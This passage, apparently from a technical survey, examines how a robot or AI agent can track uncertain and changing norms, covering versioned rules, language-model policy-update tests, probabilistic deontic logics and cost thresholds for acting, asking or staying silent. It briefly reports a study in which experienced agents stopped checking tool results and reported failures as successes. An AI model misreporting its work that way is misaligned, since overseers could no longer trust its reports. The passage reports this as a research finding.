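The number of people matters too, provided they act independently. If a fresh belief starts at 0.99, one person talking without being hushed lowers it to 0.86, and a second lowers it to 0.28. But two friends chatting to each other provide roughly one piece of evidence, and so does a party of 30 tourists whose guide has missed the sign. Deviations by separate people on different days are much better evidence. Who is talking also matters, since a librarian who chats at her desk in the reading room is more likely than a tourist to know about the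 ban.

An official notice is different, because if the management has the authority to lift the ban, its decision ends the ban and the robot doesn't need to wait for visitors to start talking. The robot does need to check whether the notice is genuine, which rooms it covers, and when it takes effect. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) shows why coverage matters. If someone says "You must help cook on Monday" and later "You cannot help cook in the morning", the later statement prevails only on Monday morning, and the duty to help on Monday afternoon remains.

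Widespread violation does not repeal a norm that an authority enacted. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which examines software for retrieving legal texts, describes a legal system as changing only through its own operations, so a program cannot infer from news coverage or trends in public discussion that a norm is obsolete. A convention, however, can end simply because people stop expecting each other to follow it. The robot should therefore keep separate beliefs about whether the written ban is in force and whether anyone still expects silence. If the ban is in force but nobody expects silence, visitors can probably talk without trouble, but the library may still hold the robot's operator to the written rule.

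Behaviour can also be a poor guide to whether a convention has ended. Muralidharan and colleagues had their 12 agents play in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent could contribute up to 10 points to its group's fund, which the simulation multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. When the researchers disrupted the groups, the agents' expectations recovered faster than their behaviour. An observer who watched only the contributions could conclude that a norm had gone even though the agents already agreed on it again.

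The agents saw their own answers before making later decisions, which complicates that result. Adding the questions raised average payments by 0.58 to 1.39 points, depending on the model, so asking them partly created what they were meant to measure. A robot that asks every reader whether talking is still forbidden might have a similar effect.

### Reacting too early or too late

A robot that reacts to every deviation will keep dropping norms that still exist, while one that waits for overwhelming evidence will follow norms that ended long ago. Suppose 20 people visit the reading room each day, and the robot treats the ban on talking as gone once it sees a set number of people in one day talk without being hushed. On the earlier figures, 5% of visitors talk despite the ban and half of them are hushed, so 2.5% talk without being hushed. Without a ban, nearly 40% do.

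| Unhushed talkers required in a day | Chance of a false alarm, if the ban is in force | Chance of missing the change, if the ban has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 5.5% |

If the robot requires only one talker, it will raise a false alarm on two days out of five. If it requires three, it will raise one about once every 11 weeks and will nearly always notice a real change on the first day. These figures assume that visitors act independently, so a single tour group could still fool it. They also depend on how busy the room is. With only five visitors a day, the three-talker rule would miss a real change on 69% of days.

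The best setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the robot wrongly decides that the ban on talking has ended, it disturbs a few readers until somebody hushes it. If it fails to notice that the ban has ended, visitors go without answers, possibly for months, because nobody corrects a robot for staying silent. Seeing three people talk would therefore be plenty of evidence that the ban has ended. But if the norm requires staff to keep a fire exit clear, dropping it too early could kill people and keeping it too long does little harm, so the robot should wait for official notice no matter how many people leave bags in the way.

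The balance also changes when the norm is a new prohibition. If the library may have banned photographs of readers' desks, the robot misses one search for misplaced books by stopping a day early, but if it stops a day late, it will have taken banned photographs, which it cannot undo. Designers who require the same amount of evidence for adopting and dropping norms will get at least one of these cases wrong.

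### Effective dates, versions and unfinished tasks

A change to a norm has more than one date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* distinguishes the time when a norm has legal effect from the time when officials recorded it. Legal effect can itself involve two dates, because a law may enter into force on one date and apply only from another. Suppose the library decides on 3 March to ban photographs of desks from 1 April. A robot that replaces its rules as soon as the email arrives stops taking photographs four weeks early, and one that updates its rules every January keeps taking them for nine months after the ban starts.

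Governatori and Rotolo treat a legal system as a series of versions, each with its own timeline. To assess conduct, a reviewer then needs both the date of the conduct and the date of the version being applied. Suppose the robot photographs a desk on 20 March, and in May the management backdates the ban to 1 March. The photograph was permitted under the March version but is a violation under the May version. The reviewer needs the May version to decide what should happen to the photograph, and the March version to decide whether the robot behaved reasonably.

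To make that possible, the robot has to keep old rules without acting on them. *SkillCycle* (2026) does this for rules that an agent writes for itself while practising household tasks in a simulator. When one rule appeared to do more harm than good (the agent succeeded nine times with it and 15 times without it), the system deactivated the rule but kept its text in an archive. In *VEPA* (2026), a language model proposes deleting a safety rule or splitting it into narrower ones, and ordinary software rejects the new set if any two rules give opposite decisions on the same case.

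The archive can cause mistakes if the agent reads old versions while deciding. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two ways of showing a language model facts that had changed. The model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly with a written history, but only 72 with a structured record that included the superseded versions, because it sometimes gave the old value. The test used facts, but an agent could confuse old and new rules in the same way. It is safer to show the agent only the rules that apply now and keep the old versions for reviewers.

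An agent can't tell from a link to a rule's original source that the rule is out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a test in which an agent inherits a one-line memory of a constraint, taken from a record from day 31. A new record replaces that one on day 68, and the agent has to decide what to do on day 79. The memory still correctly identifies its source, but the agent can discover the replacement only by using one of a limited number of checks on that memory.

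When an activity begins before a norm changes and ends afterward, a separate rule is needed to determine which version applies. In a tax example from Governatori and Rotolo, a norm in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for anyone whose taxable income exceeds $100,000, and an employee passes that limit on 4 January. On 15 February, the legislature cuts the rate to 30%. If she files her return on 20 January, she pays 50%, but if she files after 15 February, she pays 30% on the same income. Here the filing date determines the rate, but a legislature could instead use the date she earned the money. An agent cannot tell which rate applies from the old and new rates alone, so it should look for a transitional provision.

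If no rule covers tasks already under way when a norm changes, a task made up of separate actions is fairly easy to handle. If a robot has photographed 15 of 40 desks when a ban on photographing them takes effect, it should leave the other 25 alone, because each photograph would be a new violation. If a ban on trolleys in the reading room begins while the robot is pushing one through, it may not be able to stop so cleanly, and leaving by the nearest door is better than standing still. In both cases the robot has to check the norms during the task and replan if they have changed, because a check at the start would have found nothing wrong.

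### Tests of models with revised policies

Agents built on language models can receive a new policy in their instructions, but they don't necessarily follow it. *SingGuard* (2026), which studies models that screen content for violations, reports that a model trained under a fixed policy often learns to associate certain content with a fixed verdict, and may repeat that verdict whatever policy it receives. To prevent this, the researchers train their model on the same content under different policies, with the correct verdict changing when the policy does. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a model revises its decision about an image when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a model under one of five policies and tests it under others it has not seen.

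*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a harder case, in which training has built the old policy into the model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to follow a policy without it in the prompt. One policy was a six-level decision tree for answering questions about pictures of simple shapes. Another contained 24 rules for choosing among 13 software tools. They then changed the conditions or rules and put the new content in the prompt.

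The table compares the untrained model with two kinds of training. Standard training uses worked examples followed by trial and error. The researchers' own method, TriMPI, also trains the model on the policy text and gives it the policy during some of its practice attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Policy and training | Original policy, not in the prompt | Original policy, in the prompt | Changed policy, in the prompt |
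|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, untrained | – | 13 | 13 |
| Shapes, standard training | 47 | 19 | 31 |
| Shapes, TriMPI | 66 | 35 | 49 |
| Tools, untrained | – | 22 | 19 |
| Tools, standard training | 72 | 57 | 46 |
| Tools, TriMPI | 81 | 67 | 63 |

TriMPI's score on the shapes fell from 66% to 49% when the policy changed. Interference from the old policy can't explain the whole fall, because the same model scored only 35% when the researchers put the original policy back in the prompt. A model that has learned to work without a policy in its prompt may do worse when one is there. On the tool rules, changing the policy did lower the score, by 11 points after standard training and by four after TriMPI.

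All but one of the models in the table that were trained on the old policy did better on the new one than the untrained model. The exception had learned only to give answers, without any reasoning, and it scored 5% on the changed shape rules, compared with the untrained model's 13%. This supports *SingGuard*'s explanation, because training on answers alone teaches a model little beyond which answer goes with which picture. Still, the scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were the ones the old policy required, which a library would want to know before updating its robot's rules.

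In those tests, the model received the new policy. *CRAFT* (2026), a control system for robot agents, was also tested on unannounced rule changes. When situations repeated and the robot couldn't ask, the system did slightly worse after the change than a simpler memory that looks up similar past cases (0.298 against 0.317 on the paper's measure of utility), because it relied on memories from before the change. In new situations, where it had no outdated memories to rely on, the version that could ask scored 0.167 higher than the simpler memory. A rule for detecting stale memories raised utility after a change by only 0.027 and had no effect when the rules stayed the same. The paper's diagnostics suggest that stale memories did not cause all of the errors.

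Experience can make an unannounced change harder to notice. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six language models on tools that changed without warning, and found that agents with a record of success had stopped checking their results. They then reported failures as successes, and where the documentation was incomplete they did worse than agents with no experience. A tool that fails usually leaves some trace in its output, but a robot that breaks a new norm may get no signal until somebody complains. A long record without complaints is therefore a poor reason for the robot to stop checking the rules.

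Agents also have trouble replacing information they have been told is out of date. *Supersede* (2026) cites OpenAI's own evaluation of how well its memory system updates outdated context, in which success rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026. OpenAI has not published the method. *Ground Truth First* cites a test of another system whose accuracy on updated facts fell from 68% to 28% as conversations became 24 times longer. A robot that works in the same library for years will build up a very long history, so its operators should keep the current norms in a separate list they can correct directly, rather than rely on the robot to find the latest version in its memory.

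## Representing the belief that an action may be forbidden

Even a carefully maintained list of current norms cannot represent a norm that the robot is unsure about. If "Talking is forbidden in the reading room" is on the list, the robot treats talking there as forbidden. If it isn't, the list doesn't show whether the robot has good evidence that talking is allowed or has never received any information about talking. Several formal languages can represent this difference, and some also help an agent choose an action.

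### Three states of belief

Suppose a librarian tells the robot that talking is forbidden in the reading room and allowed at the checkout counter, but doesn't mention the map room. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) uses B for "the agent believes", F for "is forbidden" and ¬ for "not". The robot has a different belief state about talking in each of the three places.

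| Place | What the robot believes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Talking is forbidden | B F talk |
| Checkout counter | Talking is not forbidden | B ¬F talk |
| Map room | Neither | ¬B F talk and ¬B ¬F talk |

Not believing that an action is forbidden is different from believing that it is not forbidden. The robot does not believe that talking is forbidden at the counter or in the map room, but it believes that talking is not forbidden only in the case of the counter. A plain list of prohibitions has no entry for either place. Software that treats a missing entry as permission will therefore let the robot talk in both places, and software that treats it as a prohibition will keep the robot silent in both.

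Engesser and Ciabattoni assume that an agent's beliefs are consistent, so it cannot believe both that talking is forbidden and that it isn't. They also assume that the agent knows what it believes, so a robot with no belief about the map room knows that it has none. They acknowledge that the second assumption is controversial but defend it for artificial agents that have full access to their stored beliefs and reason perfectly about them. An agent built on a large language model probably doesn't meet that description.

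Agents that hold neither belief can differ widely. A robot that is 10% sure of a ban and one that is 90% sure may both lack a settled belief, but they have very different reasons to keep quiet, and representing that difference requires numbers.

### Probabilities of norms

The logic of de Wit and colleagues has two kinds of formula. Deontic formulas, such as Oq for "it is obligatory to be quiet", represent norms that are beyond dispute. Probabilistic formulas represent uncertainty about norms. For example, w(Oq) ≥ 0.9 means that the probability that being quiet is obligatory is at least 0.9. Probabilistic formulas can also compare probabilities, as in w(F talk) − 2w(F whisper) ≥ 0, which means that a ban on talking is at least twice as likely as a ban on whispering. An agent can hold both kinds of formula, but the basic logic does not allow a single formula to combine them.

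A model in this logic contains a set of states whose probabilities add up to 1. Each state represents one hypothesis about the norms and has a set of possible situations connected by arrows. The arrows from a situation lead to situations where everyone does what is obligatory in the original one. For example, being quiet is obligatory in a situation if people are quiet in every situation its arrows lead to.

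De Wit and colleagues' library example has four states, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Being quiet is obligatory in the first three but not in the fourth, so the probability that it is obligatory is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. If being quiet means not talking, this is also the learner's degree of belief that talking is forbidden. In the first state, people are not quiet, but the arrows from it lead only to situations where they are, so the model can represent an obligation that people are currently violating.

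A deontic formula is true in the whole model only if it holds in every state. In the example, neither the obligation to be quiet nor its absence holds in every state, so the learner has no settled belief, as in the map room. Unlike a robot that stores only "neither", the learner also has the figure of 0.9.

De Wit and colleagues prove three main results about the logic:

- It is sound and complete, which means that its axioms are enough to derive every formula that is true in all models, and nothing else. The result covers single formulas, not every infinite set of them. For instance, the statements that a ban has a probability above 0, below 1/2, below 1/3 and so on forever cannot all be true, but no finite number of them contradict each other. An agent with a finite list of beliefs need not worry about this.
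- It is decidable, so a program can always work out in a finite time whether a formula could be true.
- The program needs an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula. This puts the problem in the class PSPACE and makes it no harder, by this measure, than the same problem for ordinary deontic logic. The program may still take a very long time on some formulas.

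The program turns a formula into a set of linear inequalities, with one unknown probability for each consistent combination of norms. Suppose the robot is at least 90% sure that talking to a reader is forbidden, and at least 30% sure that it is obligatory because staff must answer questions. In this logic an action cannot be both forbidden and obligatory in the same state, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 1. Since 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, the inequalities have no solution. This check is useful if the robot has miscalculated, but the logic cannot represent a library whose rules really do conflict.

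De Wit and colleagues define permission to exclude anything obligatory, but under one of their axioms, every obligatory action is permitted. Together these imply that nothing is obligatory, so the probability in the library example would have to be 0 instead of 0.9. Another of the paper's rules makes every logical truth obligatory, so the axioms are inconsistent under this definition. The standard definition, which Engesser and Ciabattoni use, avoids the problem by counting an action as permitted whenever it is not forbidden. It also fits de Wit and colleagues' models, where every situation has at least one arrow and so no action is both obligatory and forbidden. With the standard definition, the probability that talking is permitted in the example is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1.

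De Wit and colleagues' second logic gives each agent its own probabilities, including probabilities about other agents' beliefs. In their example, one agent is 90% sure that another considers an obligation to be quiet at most 20% likely. A robot might believe this about a tourist who has missed the sign, and so learn little about the norm from hearing the tourist talk. This logic is also complete and decidable, but they do not prove a limit on the memory it needs.

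Neither logic has conditional norms, such as a ban that applies only when the reading room is occupied. The poster *Rule rather than Exception* (de Wit, 2023) sketches an extension that would include them, along with norms that have exceptions. The extension distinguishes "talking is normally permitted" from "I am uncertain whether talking is permitted". The first is a general rule that can have exceptions, while the second describes the agent's own knowledge, so finding an exception does not refute it. A robot could be certain that the library normally permits talking and equally certain that the reading room is an exception. The poster leaves open whether an agent should prefer a conclusion it is 80% sure of to a competing one it is 70% sure of.

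### Conditional norms and the least serious violation

Engesser and Ciabattoni store each conditional norm as a separate item with its own condition. An ordinary "if" statement would not work, because in classical logic it is true whenever its condition is false. "If there is a fire, visitors must sing" would count as a norm on any day without a fire. In their logic, a stored norm creates an actual obligation or prohibition once its condition is met.

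Their logic also allows the same action to be both obligatory and forbidden, so it can represent a reader who is banned from talking but has a duty to answer. Norms can require or forbid only simple actions, not combinations of them. This blocks Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, but the inference is valid in de Wit and colleagues' logic.

A norm's condition can refer to the agent's beliefs. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example, a self-driving car is considering moving right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and there may be a cyclist on that side. One possible norm forbids moving right if the car believes a cyclist is there. A stricter one forbids it if the car cannot rule out a cyclist. When the car has no belief either way, only the stricter norm applies. Even then, the car may not believe that moving right is forbidden, because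 it may not know the norm.

The agent adds up the weights of the norms that each option would violate, assuming the worst about anything its beliefs don't settle. It takes the option with the lowest total. Suppose the duty to move right for an emergency vehicle has a weight of 1, and a ban on moving right when a cyclist is present has a weight of 2. The car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief about whether a cyclist is present.

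| Decision | Violations if there is a cyclist | Violations if there is no cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car therefore does not move right. If there is a cyclist, this is also the best choice given the facts. If there isn't, moving right would have violated no norm, so the subjectively best choice differs from the objectively best one.

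Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case because averaging would require the possibilities to be equally likely, and nothing in the model makes them so. But this method ignores probabilities even when the agent has them. If the chance of a cyclist were 1%, the car would still stay put, even though moving right would violate norms with an average weight of only 0.02 and staying put would certainly violate norms with a weight of 1.

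The same rule applies when the agent is unsure about the norm itself. If the robot cannot rule out a ban on talking that its designers have listed as relevant, the worst case includes that ban, however unlikely it is. With a weight of 2 for the possible ban and 1 for a known duty to answer, the robot would stay silent in the map room. It makes the same choice whether it has no belief about a ban or is sure of it, so its three states of belief lead to only two choices.

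Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the subjectively and objectively best choices coincide if four requirements are met. Each norm's condition must concern only the agent's own beliefs. The agent must have a definite belief about whether each norm is in force and whether what it requires or forbids is the case, unless these are up to the agent. The agent's beliefs about everything outside its control must be true. Every available decision must be consistent with the description of the problem.

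They rewrite the car's norms to meet these conditions. The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. It must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. Each norm has a weight of 1. If the car has no belief about a cyclist, staying put violates no norm, whether or not a cyclist is there. The two norms can never apply together, so neither needs priority.

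Rewriting the norms achieves agreement by changing what they require. If the road is clear, the emergency vehicle still gets stuck behind the car, but this no longer counts as a violation. That may be reasonable, because nobody can obey a rule that depends on facts they cannot know, but the car's choice is no better for the patient in the ambulance. The proof also excludes agents that don't know whether a norm is in force, which are the most relevant kind here.

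When norms and beliefs have this restricted form, a program can quickly translate the choice into a standard problem called weighted partial MaxSAT. A solution must satisfy some constraints and can break others for a penalty, and the aim is to minimise the total penalty. Existing software can solve many such problems, though they are hard in general. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented or tested the translation.

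### When a number measures importance

In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues assign numbers to both beliefs and norms. Their n-BDI agent extends the belief-desire-intention design, in which a program keeps separate stores of beliefs, desires and the actions it has committed to. Each norm also includes the conditions that activate and end it, the role it applies to, and any sanction or reward.

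In their example, a firefighter agent has to decide whether to obey a norm that requires it to abandon a rescue that becomes too risky. It makes the decision in four steps:

1. Three experts tell the agent that the norm has an importance, or "salience", of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to experts who disagree with the others, and arrives at a combined figure of 0.64.
2. It multiplies this by its belief that the situation is risky (0.5) and its belief that it is acting as a firefighter (1). The result, 0.32, is the norm's relevance.
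3. It compares the consequences of obeying and violating the norm. It believes that it has a 50% chance of surviving if it leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it stays, and it values both outcomes equally. The formula also counts leaving or staying as a certain outcome with no value of its own, so the agent's willingness to obey is 0.5/1.5 − 0.25/1.25, or about 0.13.
4. Since this exceeds a threshold of 0.05, the agent forms a desire to leave, with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13, or about 0.04. It then abandons the rescue.

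The relevance of 0.32 combines the probability that the norm applies with the norm's importance, so a trivial norm that certainly applies can have the same relevance as a vital one that probably doesn't. If a library robot gives a ban a relevance of 0.3, its operators cannot tell from that number whether the robot should find out more about the ban or treat it as unimportant.

The n-BDI agent also assumes that anything its known norms neither require nor forbid is permitted. So although it can be unsure whether a situation is risky, it would talk in the map room if it had never heard of a norm against doing so.

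Criado and colleagues tested the agent in simulated buildings where a fire kept spreading. An n-BDI firefighter that valued its own life and the victims' lives equally saved about 88% of the victims who could be saved and survived 77% of the time. A simpler agent that left whenever the share of burning squares around it exceeded 31% saved 81% and survived 79% of the time. An agent with no norm saved almost everyone but survived only 22% of the time.

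The n-BDI agent's modest advantage over the simpler agent may have little to do with graded norms, because it considered its distance from the door and from victims when deciding whether to leave, while the simpler agent considered only the fire around it. The norm's importance stayed at 0.64 throughout the experiment, so the results do not show how well the agent would handle doubt about the norm.

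### Obligations from expected value

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, takes a different approach and derives obligations from the value of outcomes. In the Deontic Action Model Logic, each possible world has a number for how desirable it is. An action's expected deontic value is the average desirability of the worlds that the agent considers possible after the action:

expected deontic value = total desirability of those worlds / number of those worlds

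The agent ought to take the action with the highest expected deontic value. Cignarale applies this to a puzzle about ten miners trapped in one of two shafts that are about to flood. A rescuer who doesn't know which shaft they are in can block one shaft or neither. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. The expected value of blocking either shaft is (10 + 0)/2 = 5, compared with 9 for blocking neither. The rescuer therefore ought to block neither, even though this is certainly not the best choice given the facts.

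Dividing by the number of worlds treats them all as equally likely. If the rescuer were 95% sure that the miners were in shaft A, blocking it would save 9.5 of them on average, which is more than nine. The logic cannot yet represent such probabilities, which Cignarale leaves to future work.

The other example shows how an obligation can depend on what somebody else knows. Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first drug almost always works, but it is useless for patients with a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time for everyone. The patient has the allergy, but Alice doesn't know this, so the expected values are 50 for the first drug and 40 for the second. She therefore ought to give the first, which will fail. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. If Bethany tells her, the value of the first drug drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second, so Bethany ought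 to tell her.

The logic has no separate norms for an agent to be unsure about, so a designer would have to represent a possible ban as part of the worlds. Suppose speaking to a reader is worth 10 if there is no ban and 2 if there is, while silence is worth 5 in both cases. The logic assumes that all worlds are equally likely, so with one world of each kind, speaking has an expected value of 6 and the robot ought to speak. But if the robot is 90% sure of the ban, the expected value should be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, and it ought to stay silent. The assumption would therefore make the robot ignore most of what it had learned about the norm.

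Cignarale also claims that the logic is sound and complete, but one printed axiom is wrong. It covers obligations with a negated condition and omits the requirement that the action have the highest expected value. As printed, it implies that the rescuer ought to block shaft A, which contradicts the paper's solution to the puzzle. Adding the requirement removes this contradiction.

### What each approach can represent

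| Approach | Conditional norms | Conflicting norms | Degrees of belief | Guidance for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Wit and colleagues | No | Not within a single state | Yes, about norms | None |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni | Yes, including conditions about beliefs | Yes, with weights to choose between them | No, only the three states | Minimise the weight of violations in the worst case |
| Criado and colleagues | Yes, with conditions that start and end the norm | Left aside | Yes, about facts; a norm's number is its importance | Obey if willingness exceeds a threshold |
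| Cignarale | Limited | No stored norms, but equally good actions give several obligations | No, all worlds are equally likely | Take the action with the highest expected value |

Conditional obligations in Cignarale's logic are limited because the condition only has to be true after the action and does not change which worlds go into the average. To conclude that the rescuer ought to block shaft A if the miners are there, the agent first has to remove the worlds where the miners are in shaft B.

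None of the four provides everything the library robot needs. Engesser and Ciabattoni's conditional norms fit best, because the library's rules vary by room and sometimes conflict, but the robot also needs degrees of belief about those norms. Having the robot believe any norm that is at least 90% likely would be a poor way to add them, because the robot could combine its beliefs into a conclusion that is probably false. If ten independent norms each have a probability of 0.9, the robot would believe that all ten are in force, although the probability of that is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

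It is safer to keep the probabilities and give each conditional norm two numbers, one for how likely it is to be in force and one for how serious a violation would be. The robot can combine them when it has to act. De Wit and colleagues' method could still check the probabilities for consistency, but only after someone replaced its underlying logic with one that allows conflicts.

### Where the numbers come from

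The logics take these probabilities as given. De Wit and colleagues chose the ones in their library example, but a real robot would have to estimate them from signs, instructions and people's behaviour, using methods such as Bayesian updating. Their logic also accepts a range, so if the evidence puts the probability that talking is permitted between 0.27 and 0.64, the robot can store those limits as two inequalities instead of an exact figure.

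The weights of violations are judgments about what matters, so evidence about which norms exist cannot determine them. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's system, the weights also encode priorities. A more specific norm can have a higher weight than a general one, so that it prevails when both apply. Since the agent adds the weights up, they also determine how many minor violations are as bad as a serious one. If talking in the reading room has a weight of 1 and blocking a fire exit has a weight of 10, the robot would rather block the exit than talk 11 times. Few librarians would agree, so the people responsible for the library should check what the weights imply in particular cases before the robot uses them.

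Asking several experts does not necessarily produce better numbers. Criado and colleagues' experts give a norm an importance of 0 to report that it has been abolished. Suppose the expert who rated the firefighters' norm at 0.2 learns that it no longer exists and changes the rating to 0, while the other two have not heard. The combined importance should fall, but it rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.65, because the formula gives less weight to an expert who disagrees more. Discounting unusual opinions protects the agent from an unreliable expert, but it can also make the agent ignore the first expert to hear about a change. An agent should verify a report that a norm has been abolished instead of averaging it with the other ratings.

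Cignarale assumes that everyone agrees on how desirable each outcome is. In a library, a reader who wants an answer may disagree with the person trying to study at the next table. The robot's designers cannot settle that disagreement by observing more visitors, so somebody with authority over the library has to decide how much each interest counts.

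## Choosing when an action may be forbidden

Suppose a visitor in the map room asks where the atlases are, and the robot has found no rule about talking there. Even after the library has decided how much each interest counts, the robot needs a rule for turning its beliefs into a choice. It could treat everything as permitted unless it knows of a ban, or as forbidden unless it knows of a permission. It could also weigh the probability of a ban against the consequences, guard against the worst plausible norm, or ask someone.

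### What it means to find no rule

The robot may have missed a rule, or the library may not have one. Alchourrón and Bulygin call the absence of a rule a normative gap. It differs from the gap of knowledge described in the first section, where only facts are missing. *Legal Gaps* (Chiassoni, 2021) gives an example in which citizens must pay income tax and farmers must not pay it. These norms conflict for a citizen who farms. They don't cover someone who is neither a citizen nor a farmer, and learning more about that person would not settle whether they must pay.

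When judges lack facts, they rely on presumptions, such as the rule that a claimant who proves nothing loses. When they lack a norm, they have to supply one, and two standard methods for doing so can give opposite results. In another of Chiassoni's examples, a law gives mothers paid parental leave but doesn't mention fathers. A judge who reasons by analogy gives fathers leave too, while one who reasons by contrast concludes that only mothers have the right. The robot would face the same problem if a sign allowed talking in the café, because it could infer either that talking is allowed in similar rooms or that it is allowed only there.

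Experts can know every relevant text and still disagree about a gap. *The Uncertain Limits of Law* (Navarro, 2018) describes a gap that Alchourrón and Bulygin found in two articles of Argentina's old civil code on returning real estate that had changed hands. Three facts mattered: whether the person who transferred the property acted in good faith, whether the present holder did, and whether the holder gave something in return for it. In seven of the eight combinations, lawyers thought the holder had to return the property. The articles didn't settle the eighth, in which both people acted in good faith and the holder had given something in return. One well-known lawyer thought the holder could keep the property, and another thought the holder had to return it.

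If the robot asks a librarian about the map room, her answer may report an existing rule or make a new one. As Åqvist (2008) explains, Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguish a norm, which requires, permits or forbids something, from a statement about what an authority's norms are. "You may talk in here" can be either. A librarian with authority over the room can create a permission by saying this, but a colleague who is trying to report the rule and gets it wrong does not create one.

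Permissions can also be weak or strong. An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm expressly allows it. An agent who relies on a weak permission may be relying on an oversight in the rules. In an example from *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), the rules expressly allow cats but never mention bobcats, so cats are strongly permitted and bobcats only weakly.

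A strong permission gives the robot much better protection, but it can be unclear how much the permission covers. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) raises the question of whether strongly permitting one thing also strongly permits whatever follows from it. If the management allows the robot to lead tours of the map room, the robot may presumably talk there during a tour, but perhaps not at other times.

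### Permitted by default or forbidden by default

The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that legal systems have no gaps, because every system permits whatever it does not forbid. As Navarro explains, Kelsen reasoned that there is a limit to what the law can forbid, and that judges apply the law even when they dismiss a claim because no norm supports it. Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, credits Alchourrón and Bulygin with showing that "what is not forbidden is permitted" cannot prove a legal system complete. If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the principle is true but empty, because it only means "what is not forbidden is not forbidden". If it means strongly permitted, the principle is false unless somebody has enacted a norm that allows everything not forbidden.

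The robot's version of the principle is riskier than Kelsen's because it depends on what the robot knows. An agent that has read no rules knows of no bans, so default permission would let it do anything. Default permission works best when the agent has properly searched for rules, the possible harm is small, and people will object quickly if the agent is wrong. It also lets people try new things without first seeking approval, which is a good reason for a free society to apply it to its citizens.

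Default prohibition works best when an agent is using somebody else's power and could do irreversible damage. English law lets private citizens do anything it does not forbid, but lets public bodies do only what it allows. A robot carrying the keys to the archive is more like an official than a private citizen, so a short list of permitted uses of the keys is safer than a list of bans. Outside such a narrow area, the rule would absurdly forbid ordinary actions, such as turning left or waiting for a lift, because few libraries have expressly permitted them. And if the robot has a duty to answer visitors, staying silent may also violate a norm.

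Neither default depends on how likely a ban is, so the robot would make the same choice whether the chance was 1% or 90%.

### Weighing probability against cost

Suppose that answering the visitor brings a benefit of 2, that a violation costs 50, and that staying silent is worth 0. Let p be the probability that talking is forbidden. The visitor finds the atlases whether or not the robot breaks a norm, so the robot always gets the benefit:

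value of acting = 2 − 50p

This is positive when p is below 2/50, or 4%. If the robot has nobody to ask, it should answer when p is below 4% and stay silent when p is higher.

Now suppose it can ask a librarian who is always right, at a cost of 0.5 for the delay and the interruption. If talking is permitted, the robot then answers and gains 2. If talking is forbidden, the robot stays silent and gains nothing:

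value of asking = 2(1 − p) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 2p

Asking is better than staying silent when 1.5 − 2p is above 0, which means p is below 75%. Asking is better than answering when 1.5 − 2p is above 2 − 50p, which means 48p is above 0.5 and p is above about 1%. The robot should therefore answer when p is below about 1%, ask when it is between about 1% and 75%, and stay silent when it is higher.

| Chance that talking is forbidden | Value of answering | Value of asking | Value of silence | Best choice |
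|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.75 | 1.49 | 0 | Answer |
| 3% | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0 | Ask |
| 31% | −13.50 | 0.88 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | −43.00 | −0.30 | 0 | Stay silent |

At 3%, the robot would be right to take the risk if it were alone with the visitor, but not if a librarian were standing beside it.

For a benefit b, a violation cost c and a question cost k, the robot should ask when the probability that the action is forbidden is between k / (c − b) and 1 − k/b. If k is more than b(1 − b/c), which is 1.92 here, asking is never worthwhile. The next table changes one number at a time.

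| What changes | Without asking, act below | With asking, act below | Ask up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 1.0% | 75% |
| Benefit falls to 1 | 2% | 1.0% | 50% |
| Benefit rises to 10 | 20% | 1.3% | 95% |
| Violation cost falls to 10 | 20% | 6.3% | 75% |
| Violation cost rises to 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 75% |
| Question cost falls to 0.1 | 4% | 0.2% | 95% |
| Question cost rises to 1.5 | 4% | 3.1% | 25% |
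| Question cost rises to 2 | 4% | 4% | Never ask |
| Silence is worth −3 | 10% | 1.1% | 90% |

The harm a violation would do affects when the robot should start asking, but not when it should stop asking and stay silent. A robot that asks a reliable librarian never commits the violation, so the upper limit depends only on the benefit of the action and the burden of asking. Reducing that burden widens the range at both ends. A library that gives its robot a quick way to reach staff will therefore get fewer violations and less needless silence.

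In the last row, the visitor loses something if the robot says nothing. The thresholds are the same as for a benefit of 5, because they depend only on the difference between speaking and staying silent.

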